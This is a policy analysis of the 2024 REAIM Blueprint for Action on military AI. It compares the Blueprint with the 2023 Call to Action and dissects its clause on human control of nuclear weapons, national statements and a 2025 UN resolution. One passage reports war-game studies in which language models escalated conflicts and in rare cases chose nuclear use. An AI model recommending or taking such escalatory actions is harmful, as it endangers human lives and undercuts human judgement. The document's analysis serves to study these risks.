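In point 6 of the Call to Action, governments noted that AI can "shape and impact decision making" and promised to "work to ensure" that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions. The Blueprint states without qualification that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. As a principle this is clearly stronger, since a government could try to ensure human responsibility, fail, and still have kept the earlier promise. It also applies to the effects of AI as well as to decisions.

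But the older wording had the advantage of acknowledging that responsibility is difficult because software that gives a commander a ranked list of targets has already influenced the choice. It also promised work on the problem, while the Blueprint only commits to discussing accountability frameworks, among other measures. The Blueprint also omits the statement in point 11 of the Call to Action that military decision-making is "distributed", meaning that many people contribute to one decision, which makes it hard to say who should answer for a bad strike.

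The wording on the human role also became stronger, moving from oversight to judgement and control. An overseer watches a system and may intervene, whereas a person who exercises judgement and control decides what it does. The Blueprint applies judgement and control to the use of force, which the 2023 point on oversight does not mention. It also extends human involvement back to a system's development and says this involvement "needs to be maintained". However, it asks only for measures that "relate to" judgement and control, which limits the gain.

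The Blueprint also omits a useful clause from the 2023 text, which called for oversight while "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". Suppose a system proposes 40 targets an hour and one officer has to approve each of them. The officer has 90 seconds per target, and less if anything else needs attention. A government that took the 2023 clause seriously would have to ask whether this was enough time. Under the Blueprint, it could cite the officer's approval as human control. Pathways to Action later restored part of the idea by listing fatigue among the things to consider.

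The passage on military personnel changed in a similar way. Point 13 said that personnel should understand the characteristics of AI systems and the possible consequences of their limitations, such as biased data. It also called for training on how users interact with the systems and rely on them. The Blueprint focuses on outputs and adds that personnel should be able to explain and trace them, which matters when something goes wrong. But it drops the concern about reliance, and the corresponding principle now includes "trust". Yet Afina reported that some officials at the consultations thought too much reliance on AI outputs could help a conflict escalate.

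### What the drafters softened or left out

The clearest retreat is on data. In 2023 governments affirmed that data for military AI should be collected, used, shared, archived and deleted in line with international law. They also wanted adequate mechanisms to protect data and ensure its quality, starting early in the design phase and covering training data, the examples from which a system learns. In Seoul they acknowledged only that they needed to discuss such mechanisms further. The Seoul passage does not mention data quality or training data, although the Blueprint refers elsewhere to bias in data.

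The Blueprint covers data governance, but less firmly than the text agreed at the summit the Netherlands hosted a year and a half earlier. Later descriptions tend to miss this difference. Harjani, in a commentary for RSIS, named data governance as one of the Blueprint's promising points, and the Dutch government listed it among the document's main subjects in its 2025 letter to parliament.

No government has publicly explained the change. One possible reason is that the consultations showed how unprepared many states were. Afina listed data governance among the subjects needing more research, and noted that suitable local data can be hard to find in countries still digitising their records and services. Such countries may have preferred to discuss data governance rather than commit to a standard they could not meet. This is a guess, and larger military powers may have had other reasons for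 avoiding rules on sensitive data.

Point 8 of the Call to Action warned that an armed force that adopts AI too late may be at a disadvantage, while one that adopts it too early, without enough research, testing and assurance, may cause accidental harm. The Blueprint has neither warning, only a statement in paragraph 12 that work on responsible AI does not hamper innovation. Omitting the first warning is perhaps no great loss, since fear of falling behind drives arms races, but the second was the only place in either document where governments admitted that a military could introduce AI too soon.

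Companies are also less prominent in the Blueprint. In 2023, governments noted that most AI development happens in the civilian sector, so they called on the private sector directly and encouraged firms to share good practices while allowing for national security and commercial secrets. The Blueprint mentions industry only in lists of stakeholders.

This may reflect a disagreement that Afina found both between and within regions. Some states saw setting norms as a sovereign right and wanted companies only to help implement them. Others wanted industry and civil society to take part in the formal discussions. Paragraph 11, which invites industry to support practical measures "as appropriate", is closer to the first view but does not rule out the second.

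The Blueprint gives developers little guidance on whether building systems for a war effort could count as direct participation in hostilities, which would make the developers themselves lawful targets. Some Asian and Latin American governments wanted companies to consider this question.

The Blueprint partly keeps the admission of ignorance in point 3. In The Hague, governments recognised that they "do not and cannot fully comprehend and anticipate" the consequences of military AI. The Blueprint refers to "foreseeable and unforeseeable risks", which is less candid because it describes the risks rather than the limits of governments' understanding. But it also lists continuous monitoring among the measures for discussion, a sensible response to effects that nobody can predict.

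### Was the Blueprint more "action-oriented"?

In June 2023 the Dutch government, which hosted the summit in The Hague, told parliament that it would spend the next year making the Call to Action more concrete. Its eventual goal was international agreement on norms for military AI, based on existing law.

On the day of the endorsement, government representatives described the new text as more action-oriented. They said it matched more advanced discussions and military developments such as Ukraine's AI-enabled drones, Lee reported in *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*. An earlier report by Lee that day mentioned "more practical guidelines" than in 2023. In *Dr Ng* (MINDEF, 2024), Singapore's defence ministry credited the Blueprint with both "detailed recommendations" and practical guidelines.

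The claim is fair if it means that the Blueprint names more things a government could do than the Call to Action does. The Call to Action mentions appropriate "safeguards" and little else that specific. The Blueprint mentions legal reviews, testing protocols, accreditation, national oversight and exercises, which a defence ministry could assign to someone.

"Guidelines" is not a very fair description of the Blueprint's paragraphs. A guideline on testing would tell a ministry what to test, at what stage and against what standard, and the Blueprint specifies none of this. Writing for RSIS, Harjani considered it a step up from the very broad 2023 text, which had concentrated on dialogue and building a community, but he also found no guidance on implementation. Palayer and Bruun called its 20 paragraphs "20 actions", which overstates what they do, since most of them ask stakeholders to recognise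 or stress something.

The Blueprint only partly covers the three examples of action that Brekelmans gave Reuters (risk assessments, human control and confidence-building measures). It includes human control, and encourages confidence-building measures without explaining how to take them. It does not lay out a risk assessment, and mentions assessing risks only in its preamble. The Call to Action was slightly better on risk assessments, because point 7 at least recognised that they should take account of the type of AI and the military context. Brekelmans may have been thinking of the work to follow rather than the text itself.

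The Call to Action was also clearer about who should act. Its point 19 invites states to develop national strategies, while paragraph 8 of the Blueprint invites all stakeholders to stress the importance of having them. The longer list in paragraph 8 is an improvement, but the request is less direct. The Dutch government cited the 2023 wording when it promised to keep developing its own policy on algorithms and to encourage other countries to write strategies. It also planned, on the basis of the Call to Action, to pay for regional workshops that would train officials to train others.

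The Hague text made one explicit commitment, to continue the global dialogue, and the Blueprint makes three. Of the two new commitments, only the one on capacity-building goes beyond talking. This is a modest but real advance, because point 18 of the Hague text merely invited states to build capacity.

Before the summit, Stop Killer Robots' *Will REAIM live up to its…aims?* (2024) predicted that states would discuss their commitment to responsible use in practice but that the meeting was unlikely to produce results. The campaign wants binding law, so a voluntary text was never likely to satisfy it. But Rosen reported for the Carnegie Council that summit participants themselves thought debates on military AI had been too general and abstract to produce effective governance.

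South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs described the Blueprint as a roadmap for establishing norms. Like Cho in his closing speech, the ministry presented most of the action as still to come. Much of that action had still not been taken by February 2026, when states declared in the outcome text published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs that "the time has come to take steps towards operationalization" of the principles in both earlier documents.

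## What does the clause on nuclear weapons mean, and where does its wording come from?

The Blueprint's clause on human control of nuclear weapons comes almost word for word from a pledge that France, the United Kingdom and the United States made in 2022. The Blueprint says this control is important but does not pledge to maintain it. The shared wording could mean only that a person must order any launch, or also that people must check the warnings and advice behind the order.

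### The 2022 pledge and the American draft

The idea slightly predates the wording. In January 2021 a US commission on AI recommended that the main powers affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons", according to the Arms Control Association's fact sheet *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. In its June 2022 defence AI strategy, Britain promised to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons however it used AI.

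The clause comes from a working paper dated 29 July 2022, written for a conference in New York that reviewed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and recognises five nuclear powers: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. In that paper, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, France, the United Kingdom and the United States (2022) pledged to maintain "human control and involvement" for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign ...". They described the pledge as consistent with long-standing policy, so it required no change from any of them.

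The working paper never mentions AI. Its pledge on human control is one of nine measures for reducing the risk of nuclear war, which also include keeping weapons secure and improving communication between governments. The paper also condemns Russia's war against Ukraine and its nuclear rhetoric, which suggests that the three governments wanted to contrast their conduct with Russia's.

The Biden administration used similar words in its October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the official statement of US nuclear policy. The administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions to "initiate and terminate" the use of nuclear weapons.

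The United States then tried to spread the principle. In February 2023, at the summit in The Hague, it released the first version of its Political Declaration, which included the clause, worded as "States should maintain" (Inside Unmanned Systems, *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*).

Bonnie Jenkins, the US under secretary of state for arms control, argued that even countries without nuclear weapons should adopt the principle. VOA, the American state broadcaster, quoted her in 2023 as saying that more adherents would make it "a real norm for all countries". But no other country publicly endorsed the February version, according to *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (Depp, 2024).

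### Why the clause disappeared in November 2023

The United States revised the declaration to attract other governments, and by March 2024 more than 50 had joined. The revised text omitted the nuclear clause. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023), an annotated version from November 2023, explains each paragraph but does not mention nuclear weapons or the deletion, although Steene was a Pentagon official who had helped develop the declaration.

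Jenkins gave a brief official explanation at the launch, saying that AI in nuclear forces needed "much more discussion", a conclusion that came out of American consultations with allies. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025) recorded the remark in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

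Depp, then a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, gave a more specific reason, saying that many signatories were reluctant to agree to limits on nuclear weapons because they thought doing so would legitimise the weapons themselves. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a later SIPRI report by Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), similarly says that officials from states without nuclear weapons had worried in private that the principle might inadvertently legitimise human decisions to use them.

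A government that considers any nuclear use unacceptable may object because a rule that a human must decide to launch could suggest that a launch is tolerable as long as a human decides. The International Committee of the Red Cross finds it "extremely doubtful" that anyone could ever use nuclear weapons in line with international humanitarian law, whether a human or a machine gives the order. Some governments also suspect that talks about reducing nuclear risks help to make possessing nuclear weapons seem normal, and so distract from disarmament.

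The accounts are consistent, since a diplomat might use "much more discussion" to describe an objection that allies had raised in private. But neither Depp nor the SIPRI researchers named a government, so it is unclear which states objected or how many would have refused to join.

After the deletion, the rest of the declaration still applied to nuclear systems, because it covers all military AI. Under it, senior officials should oversee "high-consequence applications", and states should be able to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. American policy also stayed the same, because the Nuclear Posture Review already contained the commitment. But the United States lost the chance to have dozens of governments endorse the principle.

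Two American researchers suggested pursuing the principle elsewhere. Depp wanted the five recognised nuclear powers to take it up in their regular meetings. Kahn (2024), in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use*, thought a separate commitment by nuclear powers "could be an easy win", because the United States, France and Britain already followed the principle. China and Russia proved harder to persuade. A US official publicly urged them in May 2024 to make similar declarations, and Russia was reportedly reluctant to negotiate a shared commitment among the five.

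### What Seoul restored and what it changed

The Blueprint brought the clause back ten months after its removal from the Political Declaration. The 13 words beginning "all actions critical to" are the same as in the 2022 wording, but the clause opens differently.

| Text | Date | Opening words | Who is supposed to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working paper for the NPT conference | July 2022 | "we will maintain" | France, the United Kingdom and the United States |
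| First version of the Political Declaration | February 2023 | "States should maintain" | All states |
| Revised Political Declaration | November 2023 | No nuclear clause | Nobody |
| Blueprint for Action | September 2024 | "it is especially crucial to maintain" | Not specified |

In 2022 three governments promised to maintain human control over their own nuclear weapons, and a critic could hold them to that promise. The Blueprint does not specify who must maintain human control, so a nuclear-armed state that endorses it has agreed that such control is very important but has not promised to keep it. The clause also appears in a paragraph that only invites stakeholders to "stress" and "emphasize" points.

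The softer wording makes little difference for France, Britain and the United States, because their 2022 pledge still stands. It matters more for Pakistan, the fourth nuclear-armed state to endorse the Blueprint. Six months before the summit, Depp wrote that Pakistan, like India and Israel, had made no statement about human control of nuclear weapons.

In the Blueprint, the clause also has a new ending, "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons". In diplomacy, "without prejudice to" means that one statement should not weaken or prejudge another. A government that wants to abolish nuclear weapons can therefore endorse human control over their use without accepting that anyone should have them. This answers the objection that reportedly blocked the clause in 2023, which is probably why the drafters added it, although no published draft confirms this. The nuclear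 powers gave up very little by accepting the new ending, because "ultimate" sets no date and the three states that wrote the working paper had already said they wanted conditions that would allow the elimination of nuclear weapons.

Paragraph 5 contains another statement on disarmament, which is harder to accept as written. According to REAIM, stakeholders should emphasise that AI technologies "support and do not hinder disarmament, arms control and non-proliferation efforts". The drafters presumably meant this as a wish, although they phrased it as a fact. AI may help inspectors analyse satellite images, but it may also help one country find another's submarines and mobile missile launchers. A government that fears losing those weapons in a first strike has a reason to build more of them.

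### The wording, phrase by phrase

The word "and" in "human control and involvement" implies that both are necessary, but the Blueprint defines neither. Controlling a system means determining what it does, whereas a person can be involved merely by watching a screen.

Debates on this subject often use the phrase "human in the loop", which means that a system cannot take a given action until a person authorises it. A person "on the loop" can stop an automated action but does not have to approve it first. The clause uses neither phrase, and Su and colleagues concluded in their March 2025 paper that it remains open to interpretation. However, it is firmer in one respect than the Blueprint's general principle on human involvement. It leaves out the word "appropriate", so a government cannot easily argue that the right amount of human control over a nuclear decision is sometimes none.

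In "all actions critical to informing and executing", "all" makes the clause broad, but "critical" limits which actions it covers. Before a leader decides, people and machines inform the decision by detecting an attack, assessing it and preparing options. Officers execute the decision afterwards. The drafters did not mention deciding, presumably because they assumed that a leader would do it.

"Critical" is the word in the clause most open to interpretation. No group of states, nuclear-armed or not, has fully spelled out which actions it covers, as Su and colleagues noted in their October 2025 report. Each government can therefore decide for itself that a particular tool is helpful but not critical. For example, a satellite that detects missile launches is surely critical, but software that schedules repairs to its ground station is less clearly so, even though a missed repair could leave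 the satellite useless when it is needed.

"Sovereign decisions" are those a state makes for itself, by its own procedures. In the United States, the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. In India, only a political council can authorise nuclear use, and an executive council provides information for its decisions. The word "sovereign" means that each country can keep its own arrangement and outsiders have no say in it. It also makes a common standard harder to write, since countries differ in how they authorise nuclear use and how much they reveal about the chain of command.

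"Nuclear weapons employment" means their actual use. It does not include building them, owning them or deploying them, which means placing them where forces could use them. A table in SIPRI's March 2025 paper summarises the Blueprint as covering decisions on nuclear weapon "deployment" rather than employment. If that were right, the clause would apply to much of what nuclear forces do every day in peacetime.

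The word "concerning" widens the scope slightly further, because a decision not to fire concerns the use of nuclear weapons as much as a decision to fire does. A machine that cancelled a launch without human involvement would therefore also raise a problem under the clause, even if most people welcomed the result.

### Which stages of nuclear command does it cover?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is a chain of activities that countries describe differently. According to SIPRI's October 2025 report, the term in China mainly refers to software and applications for command systems, while the American definition has five functions. The table applies a narrow and a broad reading of the Blueprint's clause to those five functions. Neither reading is an official position.

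| Function | What happens | What AI might do | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | Satellites and radars watch for an attack | Sort signals and raise an alarm | Not covered | People check an alarm against other evidence |
| Planning | Staff prepare targets and options | Propose targets or revise plans | Not covered | People choose which options a leader sees |
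| Decision making | A leader orders or withholds use | Summarise reports and recommend a response | A person decides | A person decides with enough time and independent advice |
| Force direction | Officers pass on and carry out the order | Send messages or guide a weapon | No launch without a human order | People confirm every critical step |
| Force management | Forces train and maintain their weapons | Predict faults and plan repairs | Not covered | Mostly not covered |

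The narrow reading is hard to reconcile with the word "informing", which the drafters would not have needed if they had cared only about the launch order. The three governments that wrote the clause in 2022 evidently meant human control to begin before the leader makes a choice. The narrow reading is clear, however, and it rules out the most frightening possibility, a machine that starts a nuclear war by itself.

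The broad reading fits the words better, but it has no obvious limit. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, a 2025 Arms Control Association article, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, called for a thorough examination of AI in every element of nuclear decision-making. He included conventional platforms, sensors, intelligence systems and computer networks, because all of them can influence what leaders believe. Under this reading, even a program that labels objects in drone footage helps to inform a decision if it contributes to a report that reaches the president, and few governments would accept a rule that extended so far.

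DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI*, published when the United States released its 2023 draft, went further and reported that the clause called for keeping AI out of nuclear weapons employment. The wording does not support this, because humans can control and take part in a process in which software also plays a role. The United States, which wrote the draft, has acted in line with this reading. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, quoted the commander of US nuclear forces, who told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission because they help it to analyse large amounts of data.

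How the clause is read matters in practice because AI will probably be used first to inform decisions about nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* predicts that the United States will start with early-warning sensors and decision-support tools. On a narrow reading, the clause does not apply to either.

### An illustration: the alarm that is almost always false

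A simple calculation shows why the informing stage matters. The figures are invented. Suppose a warning system checks the sky at regular intervals, detects 99% of real attacks, and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the checks made when there is no attack. Before each check, the chance that an attack is under way is one in a million.

The system raises an alarm. To find the probability that the attack is real, divide the chance of a true alarm by the chance of any alarm:

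(0.99 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.00099

That is about 0.1%. In a billion checks there would be 1,000 real attacks, of which the system would detect 990. The other 999,999,000 checks would produce about a million false alarms, so only 990 of roughly 1,001,000 alarms would be genuine.

The system is good by ordinary standards, but attacks are so rare that its false alarms greatly outnumber its correct ones. The claim that it "catches 99% of attacks" gives the chance of an alarm if there is an attack, but a leader who hears it may easily take it as the chance of an attack if there is an alarm.

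Suppose the leader has a few minutes, sees only the alarm and orders a launch. On the narrow reading of the Blueprint, human control was maintained, because a person made the decision and no machine could have fired without it. But the leader added no independent judgment, and if they would have approved a launch after any alarm, the alarm in effect determined the launch.

A person can help, however, by checking an alarm against independent evidence. On the same figures, if a second, independent warning system of the same quality also raised an alarm, the probability of a real attack would rise to about 50%, and a third independent alarm would raise it to about 99.9%. According to SIPRI's October report, the United States uses multiple independent sensors to determine whether it is under attack. But the calculation assumes that the systems are independent. If two systems use the same AI model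 or learned from the same flawed data, they may make the same mistake, and the second alarm then adds very little evidence.

Political knowledge matters as well. If relations with the other country are so bad that the chance of an attack is already one in a thousand before the check, a single alarm is about 50% likely to be real, whereas in calm times the same alarm is almost certainly false. A leader who knows what the rival government has been saying and doing can make this judgement, but only with time to think and an understanding of how often the system is wrong.

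A country under attack may have very little time to judge whether an incoming missile is nuclear. During the May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at a Pakistani air base near the country's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to assess whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Launch-on-warning, a policy of firing missiles before the enemy's warheads land, adds to the pressure because a country that waits for proof may lose its missiles.

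The 2022 working paper also included a measure on time, in which France, the United Kingdom and the United States said they had procedures that gave leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action in a crisis". The drafters in Seoul borrowed the paper's measure on human control but not this one. They also dropped the Call to Action's clause on limited human time.

AI could help by processing sensor data much faster than people can, which may leave leaders more time to respond. A better system would also raise fewer false alarms. With the figures above, the false-alarm rate would have to fall a thousandfold, to about one in a million checks, before an alarm was as likely to be true as false. Confirming such a rate would take many millions of checks under realistic conditions, including ones the designers had not expected.

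### Do people trust the machine too much?

Steene and Jenks defined automation bias as people's tendency to trust a machine too much and accept its recommendations without using their own judgement. The November revision of the Political Declaration added that training should reduce this risk, but dropped the nuclear clause that was in the February text. The Blueprint restored the nuclear clause but does not mention automation bias.

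In the best-known real case, the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko warning system malfunctioned in 1983 and reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the alarm to be false. The incident shows that a human can be a valuable safeguard, but it is a single case, and another officer might have passed on the same warning as genuine. The safeguard also depended on more than a person's presence, because Petrov had to be willing to doubt the system and free to act on that doubt.

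SIPRI's October 2025 report describes how this kind of doubt could fade. After long experience with a system that usually works, operators may stop questioning it and begin to mistake its suggestions for their own conclusions. In their March paper, Su and colleagues warned that operators may also distrust a system so much that they ignore a correct alert. Training people simply to be more sceptical would therefore reduce the first risk but increase the second.

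None of this measures how often a national leader would follow bad advice in a nuclear crisis. Such crises are rare, and an exercise cannot fully reproduce the fear of a real one. Their rarity also means that AI models have few past nuclear crises to learn from.

Simulations provide some evidence of what advice AI might give. According to Su and colleagues, multiple studies and war games have found that large language models can speed up decisions and contribute directly to escalation or nuclear use. In one of these studies, from 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five language models play the governments of eight invented countries. All five models escalated conflicts at times, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

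This finding has limited bearing on the Blueprint's clause. The models in the experiment are several generations old, and newer ones may behave differently, although more capable models are not necessarily more cautious. More importantly, the models acted without human approval, which the clause is supposed to prevent. The experiment shows that a model may recommend escalation, but not whether a president would follow the recommendation.

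An AI tool could mislead a leader without recommending anything. Shanahan warned that combining information from many AI systems may create "false confidence" in the overall picture. A map that merges dozens of uncertain reports can look much more certain than any one of them, and the people in the room with the leader may not know which symbols are a program's guesses.

### Is "human in the loop" too thin a standard?

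Su and colleagues argued in March 2025 that governments should go further than the "human in the loop" principle, partly because states have agreed on the phrase without agreeing on what it means, and partly because a person who has the final say may still depend too heavily on a machine. Their October report quoted other experts who thought such commitments offered "little more than an illusion of safety" without benchmarks and governance frameworks.

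The principle is also narrow, because it mainly addresses inadvertent nuclear use, meaning a launch caused by an error or a misunderstanding. AI can make nuclear war more likely even when humans remain in control. For example, if AI helps one country track another's mobile missile launchers, the second country may fear losing its ability to retaliate and decide to use its weapons early in a crisis. Humans would have full control over that decision, and no machine would have malfunctioned.

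Conventional weapons can create similar pressure. Ukrainian drones, some guided by AI, have damaged Russian early-warning radars and strategic bombers. The drones carried no nuclear weapons, so a rule about decisions to use such weapons did not apply to them, even though their targets were part of Russia's nuclear forces.

Su and colleagues proposed two levels of rules instead of a single principle. All nuclear-armed states would first commit to human control of nuclear decisions. They would then identify the systems in which advanced AI worries them most and set limits for each. This would avoid having to define AI in general, which governments have never managed to do, and the limits could change with the technology.

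Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for nuclear restraint. He called the principle necessary but "clearly insufficient" and suggested possible limits. AI that assists early warning would stay physically disconnected from launch authority. Commanders would not use AI-assisted software to select targets for nuclear war plans or to choose new targets during a nuclear war. An engineer could check a design against these rules far more easily than against the phrase "human control and involvement".

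Part of a good reply comes from Su and colleagues themselves, who observed that the principle appeals to nuclear-armed states because it lowers the risk of a mistake without requiring them to change their weapons or strategies fundamentally. They thought any multilateral rule would need this quality to be politically acceptable in the short to medium term. A ban on AI in targeting would be unacceptable to a government that saw such software as a way to catch up with a stronger rival.

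A simple principle can also attract countries that would never discuss the details. Nuclear command systems are highly secret, and a government that listed every function under human control would tell its enemies something about how its system works, but it can endorse a one-sentence principle without revealing anything. Despite Kimball's criticism, the Arms Control Association described national commitments to keep a human in the loop as "meaningful first steps".

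The reply is a convincing defence of starting with the principle but a much weaker reason to stop there, because the alarm in the illustration would satisfy the narrow reading and could still lead to a catastrophe. States could make some progress without revealing secrets, for example by agreeing that "informing" includes early warning, or that no leader should have to act on a single sensor.

Any such rule would still be hard to verify. AI does not necessarily change how a weapon looks, so inspectors could struggle to tell whether a system used it, and even more to tell how much it had influenced a decision. In a March paper, SIPRI researchers considered the access needed for verification practically impossible in the nuclear field, even between states that cooperate. They therefore recommended starting with voluntary steps, such as common methods for testing AI and exchanges of information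 about the results.

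## What have nuclear-armed states said about human control since Seoul?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have now publicly supported some form of human control over nuclear weapons. Only France, the United Kingdom and the United States expressly include the information that reaches a leader before a decision, in a pledge they made two years before the Blueprint. None of the nine voted in favour when the UN General Assembly called for human control of nuclear command systems in December 2025.

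The table shows which stages of a nuclear decision each state's clearest statement since the summit covers.

| State | Statement | Information behind the decision | Decision to use | Carrying out the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Report to the treaty review, May 2026 | Yes | Implied | Yes |
| France and United Kingdom | Joint explanation of a UN vote, October 2025 | Yes | Implied | Yes |
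| Pakistan | Comments to the UN on military AI | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned |
| China | Affirmation with the United States, November 2024 | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned |
| India | Statement in Geneva, February 2026 | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Russia | Report to the treaty review, 2026 | Unclear | Implied | Unclear |
| Israel and North Korea | None known | | | |

### The four endorsers

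The United States, the United Kingdom, France and Pakistan all endorsed the Blueprint. Its nuclear clause repeated a pledge that the first three had made in 2022. They reaffirmed that pledge on 31 October 2025, when a French diplomat spoke for all three in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025) describes human control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions as a "long-standing commitment". The United States had first made the pledge under the Biden administration and reaffirmed it under the Trump administration.

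According to the Arms Control Association, France also mentioned the 2022 commitment in its national report to the 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under a heading about control over nuclear weapons and the decision to use them.

The United States has produced three further texts since Seoul, and they differ in scope. On 16 November 2024, two months after the summit, President Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is narrower than the Seoul clause because it covers only the decision itself, so a president who launched missiles in response to one faulty alarm would still have complied with it.

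In section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use requires "positive human actions". A positive action is something a person has to do, such as turning a key. Giving an officer only the power to interrupt an automatic launch would not meet that standard, so on this point the act is clearer than the Blueprint, which does not define "involvement". But the principle covers only what happens after the president has decided. Although "should" is a mild word for a statute, the act is harder to abandon than a statement by two leaders because repealing it would take another act of Congress.

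In its May 2026 report to the treaty review, the Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. The Arms Control Association treats this as a reaffirmation of existing policy, and it probably is. But the 2022 wording called for a human in "all actions critical to" informing the president, and the new report omits those words. On a strict reading, the new wording requires a person only somewhere in the process of informing the president, so a single briefing officer at the end of a long automated chain might be enough. The omission may have been only for brevity.

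When the UN asked states for their views on military AI, Pakistan noted that some states had publicly committed to "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions", supported that principle and urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it. This was a change, because Depp had found no Pakistani statement on the subject in March 2024. The word "meaningful" presumably rules out a leader who approves whatever a computer recommends. However, Pakistan referred only to decisions, whereas the clause it had endorsed in Seoul also covers the actions that inform them. It also supported the principle without explicitly promising to apply it to its own weapons.

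### China, Russia and India

China's clearest commitment on nuclear use is the sentence Xi affirmed with Biden. A year later, in a November 2025 white paper on arms control, the Chinese government addressed weapons more generally. It said that humans must bear final responsibility and control "all relevant weapons systems" to prevent unauthorised actions. The paper does not define which systems are relevant, and the stated purpose suggests a concern with weapons that act without orders. Ultimate human responsibility does not protect against a different problem, in which a leader gives an order because of bad advice from a machine.

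Russia, which was not invited to Seoul, has mostly preferred to set its own rules for military AI. In comments to the UN, it described human control over AI-enabled weapons as an important constraint and said that the human decision-maker bears responsibility for using force. It also opposed including common terms such as "meaningful human control" and "forms and degree of human involvement" in international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them.

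In its report to the 2026 treaty review, Russia nevertheless used similar language about itself. According to an unofficial machine translation, Russia says it ensures that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by the country's highest military and political leaders. The "field of nuclear weapons" could include early warning, planning and maintenance, which would make it broader than anything the other eight nuclear-armed states have mentioned. But the wording is compatible with almost any role for machines, as long as someone considers the human role decisive.

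India did not endorse the Blueprint, and it apparently made no public statement on human control of nuclear weapons before 2025. In November 2025 an Indian diplomat told the First Committee that "decisions to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans", according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). The UN produced that transcript by automatic speech recognition, so the choice of "would" over "will" may not be reliable. In February 2026 Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". His wording is somewhat broader, because it also covers decisions to move weapons or raise their alert level. Neither statement covers the information used to make a decision, and India told the First Committee that AI might improve nuclear command systems.

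### Israel and North Korea

The Arms Control Association's survey of national positions, last reviewed in July 2026, has no entry for either country. Both spoke in the First Committee on 30 October 2025 to explain their votes on other nuclear drafts, but UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025) shows no comment from either on the nuclear draft about AI, which both opposed.

Israel has never officially confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. Promising human control over them would imply that it does, and that disclosure would outweigh the benefit of the promise. North Korea's diplomat argued that the country's nuclear status was permanent and that no resolution should reopen the question. A government with that view has little reason to offer outsiders assurances about its command system. Neither state has publicly ruled out letting a machine launch a nuclear weapon, but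 that is not evidence that either would allow it.

### The UN resolution that no nuclear-armed state supported

Mexico began consultations on a draft resolution in July 2025. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes the resolution as the General Assembly's first attempt to deal with AI in nuclear command systems. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/23, which is not legally binding.

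In the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the text of the resolution, member states made three requests:

- They demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that contain AI.
- They urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming this control and putting it into practice, and to rule out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use.
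- They called for common understandings and confidence-building measures in existing disarmament forums.

The demand is wider than most of the national statements because it applies to whole command systems, not only to decisions. It also covers older automation. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* uses "AI" to mean systems trained on large datasets, not systems that follow rules written by a programmer. A restriction on AI in this sense would not cover a launch system that follows programmed rules, but a demand about command systems in general would.

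The demand applies "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", wording that serves the same purpose as the Blueprint's phrase about a world free of nuclear weapons. Zimbabwe, for example, told the committee that its vote did not authorise any use or threat of use of nuclear weapons.

The Assembly approved the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six nuclear-armed states voted against it: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Russia, North Korea and Israel. The other opponents, according to the United Nations, were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. Pakistan, India and China abstained. Of the four nuclear-armed states that endorsed the Blueprint, three voted against this UN demand for human control and one abstained.

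In a joint explanation, France, the United Kingdom and the United States briefly argued that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI, then restated their own pledge. The complaint has some merit, since the only benefits the text mentions concern disarmament, such as better verification, and not command systems. But Australia and Switzerland made much the same criticism and voted in favour, while Japan, which also wanted more balance between risks and opportunities, abstained. The complaint therefore does not seem serious enough to explain a vote against.

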